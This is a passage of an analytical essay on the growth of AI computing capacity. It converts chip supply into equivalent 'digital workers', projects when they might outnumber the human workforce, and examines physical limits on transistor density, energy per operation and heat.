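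| Largest AI data center | August 2024–May 2026 | 3.3 | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| Agentic inference capacity | one year, to 2026 | 4.6 | 5 months | 1.5 years |

AI capacity sold is growing tenfold in half the time the claim allows for transistors. Better chips explain only a small part of this. A Blackwell package performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, but it has two dies, each about as large as the H100's single one. Each die is therefore only about 26% faster, or 12% a year, since the two generations came out roughly two years apart. If other companies' chips improved at a similar rate, the number of AI dies must have grown about 2.2-fold per year for capacity to grow 2.5-fold.

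Total wafer area grew by only 13% in the latest year, so AI processors must have been taking a larger share of the silicon. If a category grows by a factor g each year and its industry by a factor G, its share multiplies by g/G each year. A share of s has headroom of 1/s, so it reaches 100% after

T = ln(1/s) / ln(g/G)

With the figures above, g/G is about 2.2/1.13, or 1.9. A category with 10% of its industry's output would reach 100% in three and a half years, and one with 1% would reach it in seven.

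AI processors still use a tiny share of the world's silicon by area. An H100's die covers about 8 square centimeters, so 15 million of them would cover 0.012 square kilometers, or around 0.15% of the silicon that wafer suppliers shipped in 2025. Counting the memory chips beside the processors and the dies that fail testing would raise the figure, but not enough to make raw silicon scarce. Supply is tighter for the most advanced wafers, the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI chips already use a much larger share of these, so they have less room to increase it.

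Once AI chips could no longer take a larger share of suitable wafers, their total computing capacity would grow only through increases in wafer supply and in the speed of each die. If wafer supply grew 13% a year and die speed 12%, capacity would grow about 27% a year, or tenfold in almost ten years. A better generation of chips or a faster expansion of advanced fabs could raise that rate, but together they would have to more than double it to reach even the 58% a year in the claim.

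## Converting chips into human workers

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, and few people have a sense of what 40 million of them could do, so several analysts have restated computing capacity as a number of people. Their unit is the digital worker, which is enough running AI to do as much work as one person on tasks the AI can perform.

The reason to compare chips with population is that if AI could fully replace labor, the workforce could grow as fast as companies make chips.

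### Where the comparison comes from

No one person seems to have invented the comparison. Moore compared transistor output with the number of ants, but only to convey its scale. *Explosive growth from AI automation* made the economic argument in 2023 in terms of investment. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared chips with births most directly in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, where they argue that companies can double the number of AI chips in a year but nobody can double the human population that fast. As evidence they cite OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later, though they warn that this growth might slow. They don't mention tenfold growth in transistors or 4% growth in population, and it is unclear who first combined those two figures.

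Around 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many AI workers a company could run by reasoning that it can run a model on the processors that trained it. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If each token takes 10^12 FLOP, the same processors can produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at 10 tokens a second each. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had a similar calculation in mind in 2024 when he wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

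Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it "irregular" to assume that a company would train a digital AI researcher on a large cluster and then fill the same cluster with copies of it. Cloud providers use most of their processors to serve paying customers, and AI researchers, human or digital, need processors for their experiments. An estimate that starts from the hardware a company already uses to run models does not need this assumption.

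### OpenAI's digital workforce in 2025

Denain and colleagues made such an estimate for OpenAI in October 2025. They asked how many digital workers the company could deploy on tasks that GPT-5, its leading model at the time, could already do. They divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

OpenAI's daily token output was estimated both from its hardware and from usage. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which 44%, or 480,000, ran models for users. These chips probably ran at 5–30% of their peak speed, so together they performed about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 uses perhaps 50 to 300 billion of its parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. On these figures, OpenAI could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a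 day.

The usage data fit the lower part of that range. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day, a figure extrapolated from 2.6 billion in June 2025. At 4,000 tokens each, those messages come to 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added a quarter to account for companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Combining the two approaches gave a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

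For the human side, the estimate uses the speed of thought, because people think many more words than they speak or write. At 380 words a minute and about three-quarters of a word per token, an eight-hour day comes to

380 × 60 × 8 / 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens

Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

This result assumes that one GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought. Epoch AI doubts that the two are equal and points out that the ratio depends on the task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need, but on many software problems it uses far more than a human programmer would.

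To allow for this, Denain and colleagues used data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and has timed people on a set of software tasks. On a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

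Combining the two conversions, they estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the task-time range, so the thinking-speed method appears to have widened the interval more than it raised the estimate.

The article's estimate of 7 million workers is inconsistent with two of its other statements. The abstract gives the number as "tens of millions", and the text describes a rival estimate of 100,000 as about 500 times smaller, when it is only 70 times smaller than 7 million. Both statements would fit a median of about 50 million, so they may be left over from an earlier draft. Readers who have seen "tens of millions" attributed to Epoch AI should probably prefer 7 million, because the calculation in the text supports it.

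Seven million is more than three times the 2.1 million people employed by the world's largest employer, and about 700 times the total staff of the leading AI companies, which is roughly 10,000 people by the same article's estimate. The 700-to-1 ratio interests people who study whether AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research unaided, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

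### Why counting brains gives a much lower number

The rival estimate of 100,000 comes from dividing computing capacity by the computing power of a human brain. Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 120,000 brains.

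Working hours explain part of the gap. Hardware that matches one brain runs all day and could cover three eight-hour shifts, so the figure to compare with 7 million is about 350,000.

The rest of the gap reflects how little compute GPT-5 needs per token. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 8 tokens a second. GPT-5 can match that rate with 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, which is 200 to 1,000 times less than the figure for the brain. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person would, which offsets some of this advantage.

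The token methods seem better for estimating what current models could do on current hardware, since they use measurements of those models. The brain method might be better for a future AI that can do everything a person can, if it needs as much computation as a brain. Nobody knows whether it will, and Epoch AI notes that the brain's FLOP/s are also hard to estimate.

### Estimates for the whole world

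*Compute as People*, a blog post from 2025, also uses METR's data, but converts chips into workers using prices. In METR's study, about $80 of AI usage replaced 13 hours of human labor. That is roughly $6 an hour, about half of what Amazon's cloud service charged for an hour on an H100, so the post equates half an H100-hour with an hour of expert work. Nvidia's installed base at the end of 2024 was about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough to do the work of 8 million people. The post concludes that even if AI could do every office task, there were only enough chips to replace about 1% of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers.

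Using rental prices to convert chips into workers is risky because cheaper hardware can make the digital workforce appear smaller. If the rent of an H100 fell to $3 an hour while the price of using the model stayed the same, $6 would buy two H100-hours, and the same 4 million chips would count as 2 million workers.

The figure of 8 million also counts people working at any one moment. Chips run around the clock, so the equivalent is 24 million people working eight-hour days, or 6 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents comes to about 15 per H100-equivalent. The two ratios are close given the uncertainty, but both calculations rely on METR's tasks, so they could be wrong in the same way.

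*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on a personal website, puts the worldwide total of digital employees at only 6.8 million in early 2026, despite a much larger stock of chips. It assumes that each one produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens a second, which is about twelve times the speed of human thought. One of its methods starts from the AI industry's revenue, about $90 billion a year, so it counts only the workers that customers are paying for, and the hardware might support many more.

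The most thorough recent estimate is by Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They estimate how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or equivalents, the industry could produce with the high-bandwidth memory that suppliers should ship between 2025 and 2027, since this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuous session of a model such as those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

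The result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the best models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job, so the agents would match the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, and match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

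| Method | Hardware | Equivalent number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's computing power | OpenAI, 2025 | about 100,000 |
| Tokens used on timed tasks | OpenAI, 2025 | 2.4–24 million |
| Speed of human thought | OpenAI, 2025 | 80 million |
| Price of an hour's work | Nvidia chips, end of 2024 | 8 million |
| 100 tokens a second | World, early 2026 | 6.8 million |
| Hours logged by agents on the best models | Chips made 2025–2027 | 140–700 million |
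| Hours logged by agents on a cheaper model | Chips made 2025–2027 | 8 billion |

Li and Bye count only hours, though they note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of the work varies. Speed can change the result greatly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the next few years of AI, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI using 6% of its compute. That is a small number compared with those in the table, but each copy would think at 500 words a second. Assuming 380 words a minute for a person, the copies, running around the clock, would get through as many words as 240 million people working eight-hour days.

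The thinking-speed method now produces worker counts that are hard to believe. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all the Blackwell chips on Earth could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if they ran Kimi K2.6, an efficient open model (from a collection of its posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). At 240,000 tokens per person per day, the resulting 1.7 quadrillion tokens a day would match 7 billion people, nearly twice the number who have jobs.

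Company usage figures are even less suitable, because they include text that models merely read. PitchBook (2026) puts Google's total for May 2026 at 3.2 quadrillion tokens, about 330 times its monthly figure two years earlier. The same division would turn this into about 430 million workers for Google alone, but that would count rereading the same text as the work of additional people. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) explains that agents now account for much of the world's token use and spend most of their tokens rereading what they have already seen. On OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion.

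### When digital workers would outnumber human ones

About 3.6 billion people have jobs. With 7 million digital workers in October 2025, the headroom is 3.6 billion divided by 7 million, or about 514. If the number grows 2.5-fold a year, as AI chip sales have since 2024, it reaches 3.6 billion after

ln(514) / ln(2.5) ≈ 6.8 years

which is the middle of 2032. If it instead grows tenfold every five years, the claimed rate for transistors, it takes 13.6 years and gets there in 2039. At the 30–35% a year that transistor output has probably managed recently, it takes 21 to 24 years.

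| Starting number in 2025 | Years at 2.5-fold per year | Years at tenfold per five years |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million (top of the interval) | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 95 million (all AI chips, not just OpenAI's) | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 7 million (median) | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| 400,000 (bottom of the interval) | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| 100,000 (brain method) | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, yet at 2.5-fold growth the dates are only about seven years apart. The calculation also depends on several assumptions besides the starting number:

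- OpenAI's capacity grows at the same rate as worldwide sales of AI chips. A single company could easily do better or worse than its industry. The transistor rate applies only if AI chips keep a constant share of all transistors and each transistor does a constant amount of work.
- Only OpenAI's chips count. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents were around 7% of the total, so the same calculation for every AI chip starts from about 95 million workers and takes four years.
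- OpenAI keeps using 44% of its compute to run models. If it stopped training new ones and used everything, the crossing would come about eleven months sooner at 2.5-fold growth.
- An H100-equivalent keeps supporting the same number of workers, about 15.
- Companies can power all the chips and find work for them.
- The human workforce stays at 3.6 billion. This is the safest assumption. Growth of 0.8% a year would delay the crossing by about three weeks at the faster rate and three months at the slower one.

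The digital workforce would also be distributed differently from the human one. The United States has 4% of the world's people, but according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China.

### Objections to the comparison

When Epoch AI published its estimate in 2025, people could do many tasks that AI could not do with any amount of compute, and adding more digital workers does not help with such tasks. METR's data may also overstate the models' efficiency, because the conversion uses tasks that AI can complete, and an hour's worth of harder work could require many more tokens.

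Physical work is a further obstacle. Denain and Rivière point out that billions of people do it, and that a company can copy software almost instantly but has to manufacture every robot. Comparing chips with all 3.6 billion workers therefore makes little sense unless robots are plentiful too. OpenAI's 7 million would match the 1 billion knowledge workers after 5.4 years of 2.5-fold annual growth.

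Denain and colleagues accept most of this. Their estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and they expect AI to become able to do more. Where AI can do a job, it is much cheaper. An hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 from a software engineer would cost $1 to $10 from GPT-5. These points defend the estimate well, but they don't establish 2032 as the date when AI could replace the workforce. AI would need both enough chips and the ability to do nearly all the work, so the date would depend on whichever came later. PitchBook estimates that agents so far handle only about 1% of the $20 trillion of work exposed to AI.

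Another objection is that a million copies of one model are not like a million different people. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why this matters most in research. A country that doubles its factories and workers can make twice as many goods by doing the same things twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery, because everyone can already use the first copy of an idea. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, likewise doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will greatly increase what AI can do.

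Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers could share what each learns on the job, and so build up knowledge much faster than humans do. Duplication also isn't a problem in much ordinary work, since a thousand copies of a good translator can translate a thousand different documents. The objection is a strong reason to doubt that 7 million digital researchers would make discoveries 700 times as fast as 10,000 human ones, but it matters little for routine office tasks.

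A conversion into workers also has to start from AI chips, not from all transistors. An Nvidia processor with 208 billion transistors counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. At 15 workers per H100-equivalent, a digital worker needs around 5.5 billion transistors, excluding memory. Hutcheson estimates that the industry made 34 billion transistors per person in 2014, enough for about six digital workers each if any transistor would do. But most of those transistors went into memory, and the models to run on the rest did not exist. Even when it starts from AI chips, the conversion gives only a quantity of work and does not imply that anything is conscious.

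The conversion is also difficult because the number of workers per chip keeps changing. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, far faster than the supply of chips has grown. Part of this fall comes from better use of hardware. Li found that capacity for running agents grew much faster than raw compute. *Compute as People* assumed that the price would fall tenfold each year and predicted that AI could replace 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027, if it could do the work.

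Whether that prediction comes true depends on which model people run. Li and Bye estimate that chips made through 2027 could provide eight times the hours of all 1 billion knowledge workers with the cheaper model, but only 14–70% of those hours with the best ones. People tend to use efficiency gains to run more capable models that need more computation. At the 2025 rate of 15 workers per H100-equivalent, all the world's AI chips would support about 1.6 billion workers by the end of 2027, assuming 2.5-fold growth and no chips used for training. Li and Bye's range for the best models is two to eleven times lower. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but someone who always wants the best available AI may be getting fewer but more capable workers per chip than in 2025.

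## What physics and device engineering allow

The projections in the last section assumed that computing capacity would keep growing at a steady rate. Companies can add capacity by making more chips or by making each chip better, and for most of the industry's history they made chips better by shrinking the transistors. Engineers are running out of room to shrink transistors in the old way. They have much more room to reduce the energy each calculation uses, and physics alone would allow the industry to become far larger.

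### Why smaller transistors used to be faster without running hotter

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what happens when all of a transistor's dimensions and its supply voltage shrink by the same factor s. To switch, a transistor has to charge a capacitance C to a voltage V, which takes energy proportional to CV². C and V each fall by a factor of s, so the energy per switch falls by a factor of s³. The smaller transistor can switch s times as often, so its power falls by a factor of s². Since s² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per square millimeter does not change.

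Under Dennard scaling with a factor of s = 1.4, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip and run each one about 40% faster without making the chip any hotter. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* credits this rule and Moore's law with a golden era of nearly four decades.

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises at least tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the voltage at which it turns on. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that leakage grew from about 0.01% of switching power in the 1-micrometer generation of chips to roughly 10% in the 100-nanometer generation. Supply voltages are now around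 0.7 volts, and clock speeds have been flat since 2004 (Constantin, *The Transistor Cliff*).

If the voltage stays constant, shrinking a transistor by a factor of s cuts the energy per switch only by a factor of s, while the number of transistors per square millimeter grows by s². At the same clock speed, the chip then produces s times as much heat per unit of area. The industry plans for this problem in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a long-range forecast by specialists from chip companies and universities. Its *More Moore* (2020) forecast that circuit area would shrink by 28% per generation through 2034, while the energy per switch would fall by only 11%. At a constant clock speed, heat per square millimeter would therefore rise by about 24% per generation (0.89/0.72 = 1.24). To prevent that, chips in 2034 would have to run at 0.8 GHz on average, although their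 circuits could reach 2.9 GHz.

### What engineers did instead

New transistor shapes solved much of the leakage problem. In older transistors, the gate that switches the current lies flat on top of the channel that carries it. In the 2010s chipmakers turned the channel into an upright fin with the gate around three sides, which gives the gate more control over the current. By Ho and colleagues' figures, 80 billion of the older transistors, the number in an H100, would leak about 520 watts, while 80 billion fins would leak about 0.01 watts.

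The newest chips wrap the gate around all four sides of a stack of thin sheets. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes the next planned design, the complementary FET (CFET), which stacks the two types of transistor that logic circuits need instead of placing them side by side. Chipmakers are also moving the power wires to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front.

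Designers also gained speed by specializing. Google's third-generation TPUs performed two to four times as many operations per second as Nvidia's V100, according to Constantin, even though Google used an older manufacturing process. Lower numerical precision also helped, because the energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts that energy by a factor of about 16. This gain will run out soon, because a number needs at least one bit and most AI models stop working long before precision gets that low.

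These workarounds make it risky to forecast from a single bottleneck. Constantin pointed out in 2023 that processors had become 90,000 times faster in 20 years, while the speed at which they could read memory had risen only 30-fold. Constantin calculated that if memory were the limiting factor, the compute for training AI models could grow at most threefold by 2030 and GPT-5 would arrive in 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025. By then, companies had stacked memory beside the processors and changed their software to read memory less often, both of which Constantin had mentioned as possible solutions. They had also run many more processors in parallel, which Constantin had thought would not get around the problem.

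### How much denser logic chips can get

In 2020 the IRDS forecast that the main dimensions of logic chips would stop shrinking around 2028, and that after 2031 engineers would have to build upward. It expected the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, to stop shrinking at 38 nanometers. The gate needs about 12 nanometers to turn the current off properly and the electrical contact next to it needs about 14, which leaves 6 nanometers of insulation on each side of the gate. All of these lengths are larger than the "2 nm" in the name of the current process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, because node names stopped matching any real length years ago.

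The pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued in 2021 that people were underestimating how much room for improvement was left. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* summarizes Veedrac's conclusion as a likely 20- to 100-fold improvement in transistor density, depending on how well engineers can stack transistors. The 20-fold figure came from IRDS's projected dimensions for 2028, which implied about a billion transistors per square millimeter, compared with about 50 million on Nvidia's chips at the time.

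This comparison was somewhat generous, since the billion figure holds only if transistors fill the whole chip. Ho and colleagues calculate that the average transistor on an H100 occupies a square about 100 nanometers wide, twice the gate pitch. A real chip may therefore achieve only about a quarter of the density calculated from its gate pitch.

Nvidia's Rubin has 168 billion transistors on each die, or roughly 200 million per square millimeter. That is four times Veedrac's starting point in about six years, but part of the gain came from catching up, because Nvidia's chips in 2020 used an older process than the best available. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a review of the 2021 predictions, Veedrac finds that the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 from 2020. SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, had not shrunk at all between the 5 nm node and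 the main version of the 3 nm node. Veedrac thinks the evidence is compatible with both views but favors those who say Moore's law is in trouble.

IRDS's dates for the end of shrinking have also moved. IRDS (2016) projected that it would come around 2024, and the 2020 edition projected 2028, so each put the end about eight years away. Veedrac notes that a feature size once scheduled for 2028 is now due in 2033. This latest change means that chipmakers will reach the same density five years later than planned, so growth has slowed while the limit has barely moved.

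The most detailed current plan comes from imec, a Belgian research center that works with all the leading chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the gate pitch and standard cell height for each node. A standard cell is a small block of transistors from which designers build logic circuits. Multiplying pitch by height gives a measure of area, and therefore of density.

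| Node | Year | Gate pitch × cell height (nm) | Density compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 × 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 | 3.2 |

Density grows 3.2-fold in 12 years, or about 10% a year. Doubling every two years would multiply it by 64 over the same period. The gate pitch hardly changes after 2030, and most of the later gains come from shorter cells, which CFETs make possible.

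TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has plans that match the start of this path. It says that A14, due in 2028, will have over 20% more logic density than N2, as imec's dimensions also imply. A13 will follow in 2029 and shrink chips by another 6%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum*. Together, A14 and A13 would raise logic density by about 6% a year. TSMC (2026) says that N2U, a smaller update to the 2 nm generation, improves density by only 2–3%.

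A surprise breakthrough is unlikely to change this before the early 2030s. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that a new node now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to full production (TrendForce, 2026). Delays are more likely. TSMC has already moved its A16 node to 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, 2026). Imec now expects the first CFETs in 2033, about four years later than an earlier forecast on SemiWiki, which also had logic density reaching about 757 million transistors per square millimeter by 2034. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that gains in density, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" during the industry's biggest boom.

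Veedrac could still be right about how far density can go. If the density of Nvidia's chips grows 10% a year from Rubin's level, it will reach 20 times the 2020 level in about 2042 and 100 times in about 2059. Mujtaba reports in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* that Imec hopes to replace silicon channels with sheets of material a few atoms thick between 2043 and 2046. The dates on that version of the roadmap are for finishing development, so mass production would come later.

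Epoch AI reached an earlier end date with a model fitted to 1,948 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021. The model assumed that transistors could shrink to about 0.7 nanometers, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and that designers could then add cores for a few more years. In its median projection, shrinking ends in 2030 and all improvement ends in 2033. The model treats the node name as the transistor's size, but imec's A7, a "0.7 nm" node, has a gate pitch of 42 nanometers, and several more nodes follow it. The date for the end of shrinking may still be about right, since imec's gate pitch stops shrinking around 2030. But the model leaves out stacking, from which imec expects most of the later gains.

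### Earlier pauses

Transistor density has stalled before and then recovered. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, collected data on the densest chips from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. They used transistors per unit of area because chip area was also growing, doubling every 8.3 years.

Burg and Ausubel found that a series of S-curves fits the data better than steady exponential growth. In each of six waves, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They suggest that each wave came from a new technology, such as the metal-oxide-semiconductor transistor in the 1960s or printing with deep ultraviolet light in the 1990s. A tenfold rise every nine years averages 29% a year.

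Burg and Ausubel found that six S-curves fit better than two exponentials, even on a statistical score that penalizes the S-curves' extra adjustable parameters, which would be expected to improve the fit. I would put less weight on the plateaus than on this result.

The search procedure was designed to find flat stretches, and Intel releases its products in generations, so some of the pauses may reflect its release schedule. The data end in 2013, when Intel stopped publishing the numbers. If the pattern still holds, the slow years since 2020 could be a pause before another tenfold wave, but imec's roadmap to 2038 does not include such a wave.

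### Why memory is easier to stack than logic

Engineers can make flash memory much denser by stacking more layers. Constantin cites a Samsung prediction of 1,000 layers by 2030, up from 96 in 2020. That would be a tenfold increase in ten years, or 26% a year, without any shrinking. Since most of the world's transistors are in memory, total transistor output could keep growing at a good pace after logic density stalls. DRAM density has grown much more slowly, doubling about once a decade by Veedrac's estimate, although manufacturers plan to stack its cells too.

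Logic is harder to stack than flash memory because it produces much more heat. Nearly all the transistors in a flash chip are idle at any moment, while an H100 uses 700 watts on 814 square millimeters of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimeter. A hundred such layers would produce 8,600 watts per square centimeter, more than the surface of the sun radiates. Engineers can improve the cooling or run each layer more slowly, but a tall stack of busy logic needs transistors that use far less energy.

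### The least energy a calculation can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, another IBM researcher, argued that erasing information always releases some heat. Imagine storing a bit as a single gas molecule in a box, where the left half means 0 and the right half means 1. To erase the bit, one must put the molecule in the left half without knowing where it started. One way is to let it roam the whole box, of volume V, and then push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. A single molecule at temperature T in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The work done by a slow piston is the integral of this pressure from V/2 to V:

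W = kT ln(V) − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2

The molecule ends up with the same energy as before, so all of the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The same minimum applies to other kinds of memory, because erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. This lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much.

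Ho and colleagues give the limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2. The error hardly affects their results, because a practical transistor needs far more energy. If a bit had only the minimum energy holding it in place, random thermal motion would keep flipping it. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the minimum.

### How efficient ordinary chips can become

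To estimate the best possible efficiency of ordinary chips, Ho and colleagues add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

E is the energy per operation, Q the energy to switch one transistor, and N the number of transistors that switch. They assume that each switch also charges one wire, with capacitance C per unit of length, average length L and voltage V. They ignore leakage, which should stay small with modern transistor shapes. For each quantity they chose a range of values that future chips might reach:

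| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The low figure of 30 switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and around 10% of them switch in a typical operation. The high figure allows for control circuits and other overhead.

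Repeated random draws from these ranges gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 sixteen-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for precision, this leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement, or roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation. At the midpoints of the ranges, transistors and wires use about the same amount of energy, so even a perfect transistor would only double the chip's efficiency.

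The energy efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would use up the 207-fold headroom 21 years after the H100 went on sale, in about 2043. If the headroom is 40-fold, they would use it up in about 2037, and if it is 1,000-fold, in about 2049.

Progress may slow long before then. TSMC says A14 will use up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, which is an efficiency gain of about 13% a year. Doubling efficiency every 2.7 years requires 29% a year. Designers would have to get the rest from lower precision, better layouts and shorter distances between processor and memory. At 13% a year, a 207-fold gain would take about 45 years.

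The estimate also covers only digital chips that turn the energy stored in their transistors and wires into heat. Reversible circuits would recover most of that energy, and Landauer's limit does not apply to a computer that erases nothing. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible circuits because these would require a substantial redesign. The estimate does not cover computing with light either, which Constantin considers speculative, partly because the channels that guide light have to be hundreds of nanometers wide.

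### How far chip technology and production could go together

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) combines efficiency with the number of chips people could power. Forethought calls the figures rough and deliberately leaves out human constraints such as regulation.

Forethought takes the roughly 200-fold improvement from Ho and colleagues as the limit for ordinary chips, then estimates how much further chip technology could improve near Landauer's limit. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, 3 million times the 10^13 Forethought assumes for current chips.

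Ten erasures per operation is very optimistic. An ordinary multiplier loses information at almost every gate, so a chip that erased only ten bits per operation would have to do most of its work reversibly. The 3-million-fold figure is best read as an upper limit for such chips, which nobody has yet built at scale.

For chip production, Forethought treats energy as the only constraint. It estimates that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, which makes 300,000-fold altogether. Collecting all the sun's output in space would add another factor of a billion. The formula from the first section turns these figures into years:

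| Limit | Headroom | Years at tenfold per five years | Years at 2.5-fold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips at their most efficient | 200 | 12 | 6 |
| As many chips as Earth-based energy can power | 300,000 | 27 | 14 |
| Both of these together | 60 million | 39 | 20 |
| Chips near Landauer's limit, Earth-based energy | 10^12 | 60 | 30 |
| Chips near Landauer's limit, all the sun's energy | 10^21 | 105 | 53 |

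The first hundredfold increase in chips would need only a larger share of existing electricity, and would take ten years at the slower rate or five at the faster one. After that, the world would have to expand its whole energy supply about as fast as its computing capacity, minus any gains in efficiency. A 3,000-fold increase would mean capturing about half the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which would leave little room for farms and forests.

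### Heat

Almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, which gives a separate limit for computing on Earth. AI now draws about 30 GW. Sunlight arrives at 1,361 watts per square meter across the disc that the Earth presents to the sun, an area of 1.27 × 10^14 square meters, and the planet absorbs about 70% of it, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts. The headroom is

1.2 × 10^17 / (3 × 10^10) = 4 million

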